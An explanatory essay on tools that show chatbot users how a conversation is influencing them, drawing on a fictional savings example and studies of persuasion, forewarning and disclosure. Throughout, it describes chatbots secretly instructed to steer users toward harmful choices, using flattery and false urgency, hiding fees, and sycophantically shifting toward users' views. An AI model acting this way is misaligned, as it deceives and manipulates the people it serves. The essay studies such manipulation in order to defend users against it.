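# Tools that show chatbot users how a conversation is influencing them

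## What do these tools show, and what would count as success?

People now ask chatbots questions they might once have taken to a bank clerk, a doctor or a friend, and the answers can change what they believe or choose. That influence is often harmless, and often the reason they asked. But users see what looks like ordinary advice even if the company running the chatbot has instructed it to favour a product. The same is true if training has left the chatbot with a tendency to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

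Some researchers have added tools to the chat window that try to show people how a conversation is influencing them. A tool might flag a suspicious reply, summarize the tactics used across a conversation, chart how the user's opinion changes, or state what the chatbot was told to achieve. Judging whether these tools help takes care, because influence is not always bad and a tool can succeed on one measure but fail on another.

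### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's belief or choice, including by giving reasons they can evaluate. Manipulation means steering someone by hiding the aim or exploiting weaknesses in their judgment. A financial adviser might persuade a client by pointing out that the client's employer matches pension contributions. Frightening the client into signing before the weekend would be manipulation, as would giving true information while concealing a commission.

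Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. One influential account holds that manipulation is hidden influence, but most people would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and the victim can hardly fail to notice them. A defender can reply that only the intent has to be hidden. The paper *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the trickery account as the most influential, but argues against it. Philosophers also disagree about gentler cases. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation may quote a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Both figures are true, and it is unsettled whether choosing the first is manipulative.

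The definition of manipulation matters to anyone designing a warning. If manipulation is hidden influence, then exposing the influence means it is no longer manipulation, and a designer could claim success even if the user still did exactly what the chatbot was steering them towards. If manipulation is a list of tactics, honest advice will trigger warnings, since most such lists include fear and appeals to authority, and a good doctor uses both. The two definitions can also conflict. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), the chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. Because its aim was secret, this counts as manipulation by the definition above, though people could weigh the arguments for themselves and a reader going through the transcript might find little to object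 to.

### One chat about savings, four tools

Suppose Dana has £9,000 in a savings account and asks her bank's chatbot whether she should start investing. Dana is fictional, but Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) offered real participants the same opening question in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. The bank has instructed its chatbot to move savers into the bank's own high-fee fund and to keep the instruction secret. Over eight replies, the chatbot gives Dana some sound information about inflation but never mentions the fund's fee. It also compliments her on how carefully she thinks about money, tells her that most customers her age have already switched, and warns her that the offer closes on Friday.

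An *influence flag* labels a particular reply as using a manipulative or persuasive tactic. Under the reply about Friday, Dana would see a small tag reading "time pressure". Clicking it would highlight the sentence and show a line about how deadlines hurry people into decisions. Flags appear during the chat, while she can still do something about the reply in front of her. The interface that Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* works much like this, except that the tags stay hidden until the chatbot's third reply. A notice then interrupts the user once, and tags appear on the earlier replies too.

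A *conversation summary* covers the whole exchange. Dana's might show that five of eight replies contained some kind of pressure, that flattery and urgency were the most common kinds, and that all five pointed towards the same fund. The summary can appear in a corner of the screen and update as she types, or appear at the end. Smith and colleagues do both, with a layout modelled on a nutrition label. Seeing the replies together lets Dana recognise a sales pitch, even if a single compliment would mean little.

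*Stance tracking* measures changes in Dana's opinion, not the chatbot's wording. Before the chat, she rates the statement "I should move most of my savings into investments" at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. She rates it 48 halfway through and 65 at the end. The interface plots the three ratings without interpreting them. The chart would look the same whether she had learned that inflation was reducing the value of her savings or had been pressured by the deadline.

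*Intent disclosure* starts before the first message, when Dana reads a notice that the bank has instructed the chatbot to recommend the bank's own fund and not to mention the instruction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed users a card quoting the chatbot's real instructions before the chat, then kept a banner on screen throughout. *Identity disclosure*, a much more familiar kind of notice, tells users only that they are talking to an AI, which Dana already knew.

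The tools also have different requirements. Flags and summaries need software that can recognise a tactic from the text. Stance tracking needs Dana to answer the same question honestly three times. Intent disclosure needs somebody who knows the chatbot's instructions and will publish them, which Dana's bank doesn't want to do. As a result, the tools miss different things. The missing fee is probably the most important fact in the conversation, but a tool that looks for suspicious sentences would miss it because no sentence mentions it. A notice about the bank's aim would at least give Dana a reason to ask what the fund costs.

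### How to measure a changed mind

Most experiments in this area use some version of Dana's slider. A participant rates a statement, talks to the chatbot, and rates the statement again. The *belief shift* is the second rating minus the first, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, so a move from 30 to 65 is a shift of 35 points.

A shift in someone's answers proves little on its own, because people answer slightly differently when asked twice, and anyone who spends ten minutes thinking about investments might become keener on them without a chatbot. Experimenters therefore need a control group that goes through the same procedure without the element being tested, and they need to assign people to the groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, gullibility, financial knowledge and everything else, so a difference at the end, beyond what chance would produce, comes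 from that element.

To test whether a hidden aim influences people, researchers compare a chatbot that has one with a chatbot that does not. They test whether a tool protects people by giving everyone the same manipulative chatbot and giving the tool to only half of them.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the first kind of comparison in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants worked through imaginary decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group's chatbot was neutral, the second group's was secretly told to push a particular harmful option, and the third group's had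 the same secret instruction plus a list of psychological tactics to choose from.

In the purchase scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 28% of cases with the neutral assistant and in 61% with the secretly instructed one. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 13% and 42%. Giving the assistant a menu of tactics as well as the hidden aim made almost no difference to these rates, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect manipulation by its techniques. However, the products were made up and had no brand names, nobody spent any money, and the study used only one model, GPT-4o. Because 28% moved to a harmful purchase even with the neutral assistant, a tool that completely cancelled the effect of the hidden aim would still leave many people choosing badly.

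Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people in the US and UK ask a chatbot everyday questions about work, money, privacy, health or relationships. Some of the chatbots had a harmful hidden aim, some had a benign one, and some had none. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds of a participant shifting towards the harmful belief. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but that figure is less informative because it ignores direction and covers all the groups, including those whose chatbot had no hidden aim. With direction included, the median participant hardly moved.

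Chatbots can also shift political opinions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy the chatbot argued for. The researchers had chosen issues on which earlier participants were easy to persuade, so we can't assume the same shift for politics in general. The experiment still shows that a short chat can shift opinions by a worrying amount, at least until participants fill in the second questionnaire.

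### Four things a tool might change

Dana sees the tag about time pressure. Several things could follow, and they need not follow together.

She might notice the influence and be able to say afterwards that the chatbot was pushing her towards something. She might rate the chatbot as less honest or less warm. She might change her belief less, ending at 40 on the slider instead of 65. Or she might act differently and leave her £9,000 where it is. Smith and colleagues argue for distinguishing these outcomes and add others, such as whether the user manages to leave the conversation and whether the chatbot stops manipulating once the user objects.

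Sabour and colleagues' data suggest that people can notice an assistant's ulterior motive without resisting its influence, much as a shopper can know that a salesman is on commission and still buy the sofa. When asked for general impressions of the purchase chats, 13% of the people with the secretly instructed assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also had the menu of tactics. Yet the two groups moved to harmful options at almost the same rate. The comparison is only suggestive because the groups were small, and the gap in noticing comes down to about six people.

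Most of the argument depends on measuring belief shift, which has a weakness that is hard to fix through study design. A participant who has just read several warnings about manipulation can guess what the experimenters hope to find, and can easily report no change in belief by leaving a slider where it was. Behaviour would be harder to fake, but it is also harder to study, since an ethics board would not approve an experiment that actually talked people out of their savings. Questions about what people intend to do fall somewhere between the two.

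### Protection and discernment

To compare tools, it helps to express the benefit as a share of the influence that was there to begin with:

*protection = (control shift − tool shift) ÷ control shift*

The control shift is how far the chatbot moves people who don't have the tool, and the tool shift is how far it moves people who do. If a manipulative chatbot moves people 12 points without the tool and 4 points with it, protection is (12 − 4) ÷ 12, or 67%. Smith and colleagues' headline figure of 78% is the same measure, based on shifts of 15.3 points without their interface and 3.3 with it.

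The protection percentage describes an average shift, so 78% protection does not mean that the tool protected 78 of every 100 people. The percentage also becomes meaningless when the control shift is small. If a chatbot moves people by one point without the tool and half a point with it, protection is 50%, but the difference is unimportant. Protection can also exceed 100% if people with the tool move away from what the chatbot recommended.

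A bigger problem is that the tool might also weaken honest persuasion, which an experiment with only a manipulative chatbot can't detect. Suppose the researchers also test an honest chatbot that openly gives people good reasons to build up an emergency fund. It moves people 10 points towards a sensible belief without the tool, but only 5 points with it.

| | Shift without the tool | Shift with the tool | Share of influence removed |
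|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative chatbot | 12 points | 4 points | 67% |
| Honest chatbot | 10 points | 5 points | 50% |

This imaginary tool removed two thirds of the bad influence and half of the good. A tool should help users develop *discernment*, which means resisting manipulative or false content more than honest or true content. This one helps a little, because without it the manipulative chatbot influenced users by 2 points more than the honest one, and with it the honest one influenced them by 1 point more. A tool that cut both shifts by 67% would have the same protection figure but would teach users only suspicion. Smith and colleagues call this danger "indiscriminate distrust", but their experiment used only a manipulative chatbot, so we can't tell how much of their 78% is discernment.

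The imaginary tool's value depends on how common manipulation is. It prevents 8 points of bad influence in each manipulative conversation and removes 5 points of good influence in each honest one. If one conversation in ten is manipulative, the tool prevents 8 points of bad influence for every 45 points of good influence it removes. If we crudely treat both kinds of points as equally important, it does more good than harm only when more than about 38% of conversations are manipulative. It may therefore be worth using for somebody who suspects a particular chatbot, but it would be a poor default for everyone who asks about savings.

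## Do people notice on their own when a conversation changes their mind?

A tool that reveals influence only helps people who would otherwise have missed it. Dana might not realise that her opinion of investing has changed. She might realise it but credit the wrong cause, or fail to spot what the chatbot is doing. Psychologists began studying how people remember and explain their changes of opinion decades before today's chatbots appeared, and their results mostly support the case for the tools. The evidence on chatbots is more mixed.

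### Remembering an earlier opinion

To notice that a conversation has changed their mind, people have to remember what they used to think. In 1970, the psychologists Bem and McConnell tested whether people can do this. They measured people's attitudes on an issue and, a week later, had them write an essay arguing against their own view. People who felt they had chosen to write the essay moved towards the view they had argued. Bem and McConnell then asked them to recall their answers from the week before. A control group remembered accurately, but the people who had changed reported that their old attitude was the same as their new one.

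A later critic blamed the order of the questions, because someone who has just stated an opinion may feel pressure to give a consistent answer about what they thought last week.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes another experiment, by Goethals and Reckman, that looks much more like a conversation with a manipulative chatbot. Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put the students in groups of three who agreed about busing. A fourth student, secretly working for the experimenters, came with prepared arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. They also remembered having opposed it all along, even though the experimenters had warned that they would check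 the answers. None of the students said the discussion had changed their position.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, gave university students a text of about 1,900 words arguing either that spanking is an effective way to discipline children or that it isn't. They chose students who already held a firm view, 128 in the first experiment and 117 in the second. After reading, the students rated their belief again and tried to recall their original rating. In the table, 1 means the firmest conviction for either side and 5 means unsure.

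| | Original rating | Rating after reading | Original rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, text against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, text supporting it | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, text against the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, text supporting it | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read the opposing text changed their beliefs by about 1.8 points in each experiment, but the earlier beliefs they recalled implied a change of only about 0.4. On average, they missed three quarters of the change. Students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their old belief, so reading carefully may not protect people much. Wolfe and Williams also mention follow-up work in which they swapped the order of the two questions and got the same result, which weakens the objection to Bem and McConnell.

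The delay makes this hard to apply to chatbots. The original ratings were between 6 and 11 weeks old, while Dana's chat takes ten minutes, and a student who has forgotten a number will probably guess something close to their present view. But nobody asks Dana for a number before an ordinary chat, and she may not have had a clear opinion about investing until the chatbot started talking about it. Wolfe and Williams suspect that some of their students formed a belief about spanking only when they had to give one on the questionnaire, in which case they would have had little to remember.

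### Explaining a change of mind

Even if Dana knows that she has changed her mind, she may be wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people give one that would plausibly produce such a judgment, and they are right only when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible.

One of their examples is a puzzle that the psychologist Norman Maier set in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the puzzle within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even under persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said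 he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the real one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

Dana is in a similar position. If someone asks why she now favours the bank's fund, she will probably mention inflation, which is a sensible reason to invest. The compliments and the Friday deadline are poor reasons, so she is less likely to mention them, whether or not they influenced her. This is a reason to be wary of studies that measure a tool's success by asking users whether the chatbot influenced them.

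Nisbett and Wilson probably overstated their case. Critics objected that they never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's experiments found that participants did have some access to their mental processes. Part of the evidence came from unpublished interviews and researchers' recollections of what participants had told them. But the weaker claim, that people are often wrong about what influenced them without doubting themselves, is enough to give the tools a purpose.

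### Other people, maybe

In an experiment by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, people took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations and trembling. These people could blame the pill for how the shocks made them feel, and they tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame only the shocks. When an interviewer asked why they had taken so much, a typical participant answered that he used to build radios as a teenager and had perhaps got used to shocks. Only 3 of 12 said they had blamed the pill. When the interviewer then explained the theory, participants typically found it very interesting and thought it was probably true of many people, but not of themselves.

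People tend to think that advertising and news influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the *third-person effect*. People also recognise biases in others' thinking more readily than in their own, a tendency known as the *bias blind spot*. A common explanation for the blind spot is that we judge other people by what they do but judge ourselves by looking inward, where we find reasons and no sign of bias. If Nisbett and Wilson are even roughly right, looking inward is a poor way to tell whether we are biased.

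Both tendencies could lead a user to dismiss a correct warning. Suppose the deadline did hurry Dana, and a "time pressure" tag appears under the reply. When she thinks back over her reasons, inflation is the one she remembers. She may accept that deadlines influence bank customers in general but conclude that the tag doesn't apply to her. She may even decide that the tag's designer is biased against banks.

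But Dana could be right to dismiss the tag. A tag describes a sentence, not its effect on a particular reader, and many readers are unaffected. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the median participant's opinion hardly changed. A record of Dana's own ratings would be evidence more specific to Dana than a tag, although people sometimes accept false feedback about their own opinions too.

### Do people know how much AI moved them?

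*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) compared how much people felt an AI had influenced them with how much their ratings changed. The 304 participants rated factual claims and matters of opinion on a slider, read an AI response to each, and rated them again. After each one, they also rated how much the AI had influenced them, from 0 to 100.

On average, participants' ratings of the AI's influence rose and fell with how far it moved them. On factual claims, they moved 15.4 points towards the AI's position and rated its influence at 67, compared with 10.9 points and a rating of 55 on opinions. Responses full of phrases like "I'm not sure" moved them least and also felt least influential. So people seem to have at least a rough sense of when an AI has moved them.

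However, the slider showed participants their earlier rating while they chose the new one, so they could see how far they were moving, which is already a simple form of stance tracking. Wu and colleagues also analysed the two measures separately, so we can't tell whether the people who moved furthest also reported the most influence. In about one in ten cases, participants misidentified which side the AI had taken, which would make it harder for them to judge its influence.

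Shoppers seem to underestimate how much AI summaries influence them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product after each step, so the researchers could see how much each source changed their ratings. Finally, they ranked the sources by helpfulness.

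Participants ranked the AI summaries above the reviews about half as often as the summaries actually influenced them more. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Participants correctly identified the stronger source in about two thirds of cases, but always ranking the reviews first would have been about as accurate, since the reviews were usually stronger. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews higher although the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%.

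However, helpfulness differs from influence. A summary can change a shopper's mind about a camera and still seem less helpful than an owner's account of a jammed shutter. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it is better treated as a reason for further study than as a measure of how unaware people are. Still, it fits with experiments on biased autocomplete and shopping chatbots, in which many people also didn't notice they were being steered.

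A chatbot can also change its position during a conversation, and users may not see how much. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), people debated controversial topics with a chatbot that started on the opposite side. The users' opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. With the standard chatbot, the gap between the two sides shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7 on a five-point scale. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. Someone who misses this shift could easily take the chatbot's agreement as a sign that her argument was good.

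Jiang and colleagues report that about half the participants noticed sycophancy, but they counted people who chose the neutral midpoint of the scale as having noticed. The average rating was slightly below the midpoint.

### What users do catch

Some users notice a chatbot's sycophancy on their own. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many of the users had noticed stock praise, such as a reply that opens by calling an ordinary question "beautiful" or "fantastic". Others had tested ChatGPT. One person who relied on it for a startup gave it bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Another pretended to be somebody else to see whether the praise would change. Users also put the same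 question to other chatbots, checked answers against books and search engines, or reworded a question and saw the answer reverse.

Apart from spotting the praise, all these methods compare the chatbot with something outside the conversation. The startup founder, for example, already knew the ideas were bad. None of the methods requires users to notice a change in their own opinion, which participants in the older experiments had great difficulty doing. But the methods do take effort and some prior suspicion. Dana lacks the expertise to test her bank's advice and has no particular reason to try.

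We can't tell from Reddit posts how often people notice sycophancy, because users who never noticed it wouldn't have posted about it. Not everyone who noticed it objected. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted the affirmation.

Still, these posts are a problem for the claim that users need help. If people can already see crude flattery, they learn nothing new from a tag reading "flattery", and a tool that catches only crude tactics will mostly help where users need it least. Nisbett and Wilson's theory supports this objection, since a gushing compliment is both easy to notice and a plausible attempt to please. But even crude tactics may not be obvious to everyone. Most participants in Sabour and colleagues' purchase chats mentioned no ulterior motive, even when the assistant had its list of tactics to use.

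How much a tool adds therefore depends on whether it catches manipulation that people would miss on their own. Dana may well see the compliment about her careful thinking as flattery, but she is much less likely to notice that the chatbot hasn't mentioned the fee. To measure what a tool adds, researchers would need to test it on both blatant and subtle manipulation, and record what people notice without it.

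## Does disclosing an attempt to influence people weaken it?

Dana is unlikely to work out on her own that the bank wants her in its high-fee fund, but someone could tell her. Researchers have tested such warnings with human persuaders since the early 1960s. They have warned students about speeches, labelled advertisements, made advisers disclose what they stood to gain, and told people that a form was designed to influence their choice. The warnings usually weakened the influence without removing it. Advisers' disclosures sometimes left the people they advised worse off, and most people who knew about a form's design still made the choice it was meant to encourage.

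### From spotting a pitch to resisting it

The standard account of how people handle persuasion comes from marketing research. Friestad and Wright (1994) objected in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* that existing theories ignored what the audience knows. Most adults have ideas about what salespeople want, which tactics they use, how well those tactics work and whether they are fair. Friestad and Wright called these ideas *persuasion knowledge* and argued that people use them to cope with persuasion attempts.

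In her chat, Dana first has to recognise that the reply about Friday is part of a sales pitch. Then she has to infer that the bank is making the pitch because it earns more if she buys its fund. She may then reinterpret what she has already read. The deadline had looked like useful information and the compliment like kindness, but both now look like sales techniques. Friestad and Wright called this a change of meaning. Finally, she has to cope, which means deciding how to respond to the pitch.

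Coping can mean accepting a pitch as well as resisting it. Dana might ask about the fee, close the window, or decide that the bank is entitled to sell its products and that this one suits her. A disclosure can take care of the first two steps by informing her that there is a pitch and what it is for. She still has to decide how to respond, and she may not know how much to discount the advice.

A chatbot user may be too busy following the conversation to notice an attempt to influence her. In experiments by Campbell and Kirmani (2000), people dealing with a salesperson were less likely to suspect an ulterior motive than people watching the same exchange, unless the motive was obvious. The customers had to keep up their end of the conversation, which left them less attention for wondering why the salesperson was being so nice. Someone trying to understand investment funds for the first time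 is similarly occupied.

### Warning people before they hear the message

Forewarning means telling people in advance that a message will try to persuade them. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled experiments that warned participants no more than 15 minutes before a message arguing against their views. A typical message told university students that they should all have to pass a comprehensive exam in their final year.

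When researchers measured opinions after the message, people who had received a warning were less persuaded in 16 of 17 studies. The average difference was 0.38 standard deviations, which means the average warned person was less persuaded than about 65% of the people who heard the message without a warning.

The message still had some effect on people who were warned. Seven studies included a comparison group that received neither the warning nor the message, and the warned group ended up, on average, 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than the comparison group. Adding this to the 0.38 by which the warning reduced the message's effect suggests that the message alone would have moved people by about 0.59, so the warning removed roughly 64% of the effect. This is a rough estimate, because the two averages come from different sets of studies and the 0.21 is uncertain enough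 that the true value could be zero.

The effects also vary a lot around the average. In the table, a negative number means the warning made people less persuaded by the message, and a positive number means it made them more persuaded.

| When researchers measured opinions, and under what conditions | Effect of the warning | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| After the message, all studies | −0.38 | 17 |
| After the message, topic would soon affect participants | −0.92 | 6 |
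| After the message, topic would not | −0.01 | 6 |
| After the message, participants first listed their thoughts | −0.64 | 3 |
| After the message, another task first distracted them | +0.20 | 3 |
| Before the message, all studies | +0.37 | 20 |

Warnings worked when people cared about the topic and had a chance to think. Students who expected a new exam to apply to them strongly resisted the message after a warning, but students who expected the exam to come years later hardly responded to the warning. Writing down their thoughts seemed to help people resist, although the improvement could be due to chance because there were only three studies. Giving people another task between the warning and the message eliminated the warning's benefit.

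A delay between the warning and the message increased resistance only among people who were motivated to use the time. Three experiments compared a message delivered right after the warning with one delivered 2 to 10 minutes later. All three used topics that mattered to the participants, such as limits on teenage driving when the participants were high school students. The delay increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn attribute this to motivated people using the time to prepare counterarguments, which others don't do.

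By this account, Dana should be good at resisting persuasion, since £9,000 of her own money is at stake. But the people in these experiments already disagreed with the message, and they resisted it by strengthening the view they had. Dana asked the chatbot about investment funds because she didn't know the answer, so she may have no view to strengthen.

A more basic problem is that the warnings may have made people resist the message without helping them judge it. Wood and Quinn describe this resistance as biased thinking, in which people look for reasons to reject the message. They found no significant difference in a warning's effect between messages with strong arguments and messages with weak ones. A review of 17 studies could easily miss such a difference, but there is no sign here that warned participants were rejecting bad arguments and accepting good ones.

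### Agreeing in advance

The last row of the table covers opinions measured after the warning but before the message. Surprisingly, people had already moved towards the position they were about to hear. The shift was large when the speaker was described as an expert (0.71) and absent when the speaker was a peer (−0.04). It was larger still (0.88) when participants were told that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive.

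Wood and Quinn favour McGuire and Millman's 1965 explanation that people who expect to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by agreeing beforehand, because then nobody has talked them into anything. The findings fit this fairly well. A warning that gave only the topic had no clear effect, presumably because people can't agree with a position they don't know. When the researchers announced that the message was cancelled, the shift towards its position more or less disappeared. On topics that would soon affect them, people moved away from the message's position instead.

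This early agreement seems short-lived, so it may do little harm. But in McGuire and Millman's experiment, warned participants were just as persuaded as everyone else after reading the message. A notice that dwells on how persuasive a chatbot is could therefore be a poor choice, at least for users who don't much care about the topic.

Belief shifts that happen before the chat could also mislead researchers. If an experimenter shows people a warning, asks for their "before" rating, and then starts the chat, anyone who agreed in advance will already have changed their mind somewhat before giving that rating. The remaining shift will look small, and the warning will look as if it protected them. Taking the first rating before the warning avoids this problem.

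### Is it just annoyance?

People might resist persuasion because they dislike being pushed around. In 1966, the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom is threatened try to restore it, for instance by refusing to believe what someone wants them to believe. He called this *reactance*. If reactance explained the effect of forewarning, the warning "this speaker intends to change your mind" should provoke more resistance than a neutral description of what the speaker will argue.

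Warnings that mentioned only the intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations, about the same as the 0.42 for warnings that gave only the topic and position, which suggests that reactance wasn't the cause. Reactance also shouldn't require much thought about the topic, so distracted people should still have resisted, but they didn't. Wood and Quinn don't rule reactance out, because few of the original experiments measured what participants were feeling. One that did, by Fukada in 1986, found that people who knew of the persuasive intent worried more about someone manipulating their opinions.

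The thinking explanation is more hopeful for designers, because users who think about what the chatbot tells them can reach the right conclusions with some help, whereas annoyed users would reject whatever it says.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002) taught students to distinguish advertisements that used a genuine authority from those that used a bogus one, such as an actor dressed up as an expert. The students then found the bogus advertisements less persuasive and the genuine ones more persuasive. A simple warning would be unlikely to produce this kind of discernment. In a second study, the effect of the lesson extended to new advertisements, lasted beyond the session and appeared outside the laboratory.

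Most people think manipulation happens to others, so the third study tested two ways of showing students that they were vulnerable too. The researchers told one group that misleading advertisements could fool them. They asked another group to rate an advertisement with a fake expert, then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had been fooled. The students who saw that they had been fooled resisted later bogus advertisements most, while merely being told about their vulnerability had little effect.

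A tag under a chatbot's reply usually resembles the weaker treatment, since it tells users that a tactic works on people in general. A tool would have to show Dana something about her own behaviour to resemble the stronger one. The lesson also depended on a rule that students could apply by looking at the page. They could ask whether the expert had relevant expertise. No such rule would lead Dana to the missing fee. (Inoculation, in which people practise on weakened examples of manipulation, is a close relative of this training.)

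### What happens when advertisers label their advertising

Sponsored content is advertising that looks like something else, such as a magazine article, a blog post or a scene in a film. Regulators in the US and Europe have pushed for labels on it, and researchers have tested those labels many times. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to an overall answer. It combines 473 effects from 61 papers, with nearly 279,000 respondents.

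With a label, people were more likely to recognise the content as advertising and to understand that it was meant to sell them something. They were also more sceptical, found the content less credible and liked the brand less. But the labels had no significant effect on people's intentions, such as whether they planned to buy the product, and intentions were the outcome closest to behaviour.

Labels also made people slightly more likely to remember the brand, because they draw attention to a sponsor's name that readers might otherwise skim past. Eisend and colleagues examined the ways a label could raise brand recall and found a combined effect of 0.08, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect relationship.

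The analysis distinguishes two things people can learn from a label. Recognising that something was an advertisement made people remember the brand better but didn't lower their opinion of it. Understanding that the advertisement was meant to persuade them did lower their opinion, without affecting memory. The evidence for these pathways comes from correlations between people's answers, so it is weaker than the evidence that labels have effects at all. Still, it is a reason to expect more from disclosing intent than from disclosing identity. "This is an advertisement" and "you are talking to an AI" both tell people what they are looking at but leave them to work out its purpose.

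Many people don't notice disclosure labels. In *Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising*, Boerman and Van Reijmersdal reviewed 21 studies and found that awareness of disclosures was rather low. Among people who did notice the label, it activated their persuasion knowledge. An average across everyone in an experiment therefore combines people who thought about the label with people who never saw it.

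A label alone may not be enough, even for people who see it. *Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) describes an experiment in which participants saw a sponsorship label, read instructions beforehand that prompted them to think about persuasion, or had both. The label had a stronger effect on distrust among participants who read the instructions or already knew a lot about how media work. More distrust in turn meant more reactance. Annoyance therefore does play some role, at least with advertising, and a more forceful label may provoke more of it.

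### When an adviser admits to a conflict of interest

Labels and warnings assume that the persuader carries on as before. A human adviser who has to disclose a conflict of interest may not.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. They divided 146 students into advisers and estimators, and asked them to value six jars that each held between $10.01 and $27.06. The advisers could handle each jar for as long as they liked, so they knew more than the estimators, who had to rely partly on their advice. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In some of the pairs with this conflict of interest, the estimator learned how the adviser was paid.

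Disclosure made the advice worse, because advisers exaggerated more when their conflict of interest was disclosed than when it was kept secret. The estimators discounted the advice, but by too little. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 to a suggestion and the estimator to subtract another $2, the estimate ends up $2 further from the truth than it would have been without disclosure, even though the estimator responded sensibly to the warning.

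Cain and colleagues give a strategic and a moral reason for the exaggeration. Advisers who expect estimators to discount their advice can inflate it to compensate. Advisers also feel that, by disclosing, they have done their duty and that estimators can look out for themselves. As Moore put it in Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, participants "felt less responsibility to provide unbiased advice, not more." A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found evidence for both mechanisms. It also found that showing people unbiased advice next to the biased advice partly remedied the problem by helping them discount the biased advice more adequately.

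Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 passers-by in Pittsburgh, half as advisers and half as choosers. Each chooser picked one of two die-roll lotteries. Lottery A had plainly better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. When the adviser had no conflict of interest, 93% of choosers picked A.

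But most advisers received a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B. Some of these advisers had to keep quiet about that, while others had to write the chooser a statement saying that picking B was in the adviser's interest. The chooser then read the full list of prizes for both lotteries and decided while the adviser watched.

The share of choosers who took the worse lottery, B, was 42% without disclosure and 76% with it. Conflicted advisers recommended B somewhat more often when they had to disclose, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It also can't explain the result, because even among choosers whose adviser recommended B, compliance was 53% without disclosure and 81% with it.

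These choosers could see that A had better prizes, and those who received a disclosure trusted their adviser less. But they also felt more pressure to help and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a beggar in the street. Once both parties know that the adviser will gain from B, the disclosure sounds like a request, and refusing in person is awkward. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from a third party, when the adviser didn't know that the chooser knew about this gain, when choosers could change their minds later, or when they could decide in private.

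Most chatbot users already have some of these protections. Dana can close the window without disappointing anyone, and a notice in the interface comes from outside the conversation. The awkwardness probably doesn't matter much with a bank's chatbot, but it might matter more to someone who has grown attached to a companion chatbot or who sees a chatbot plead for a sale.

Disclosure could lead the people who write a chatbot's instructions to make it more persuasive, even if the chatbot itself has no conscience to ease. A bank that expects customers to discount its advice after seeing a notice can tell the chatbot to push harder, and the bank's managers may feel better about doing so because customers have been warned. An experiment that gives every participant the same chatbot would not measure this effect, because the researchers don't rewrite the chatbot's instructions in response to their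 own warning.

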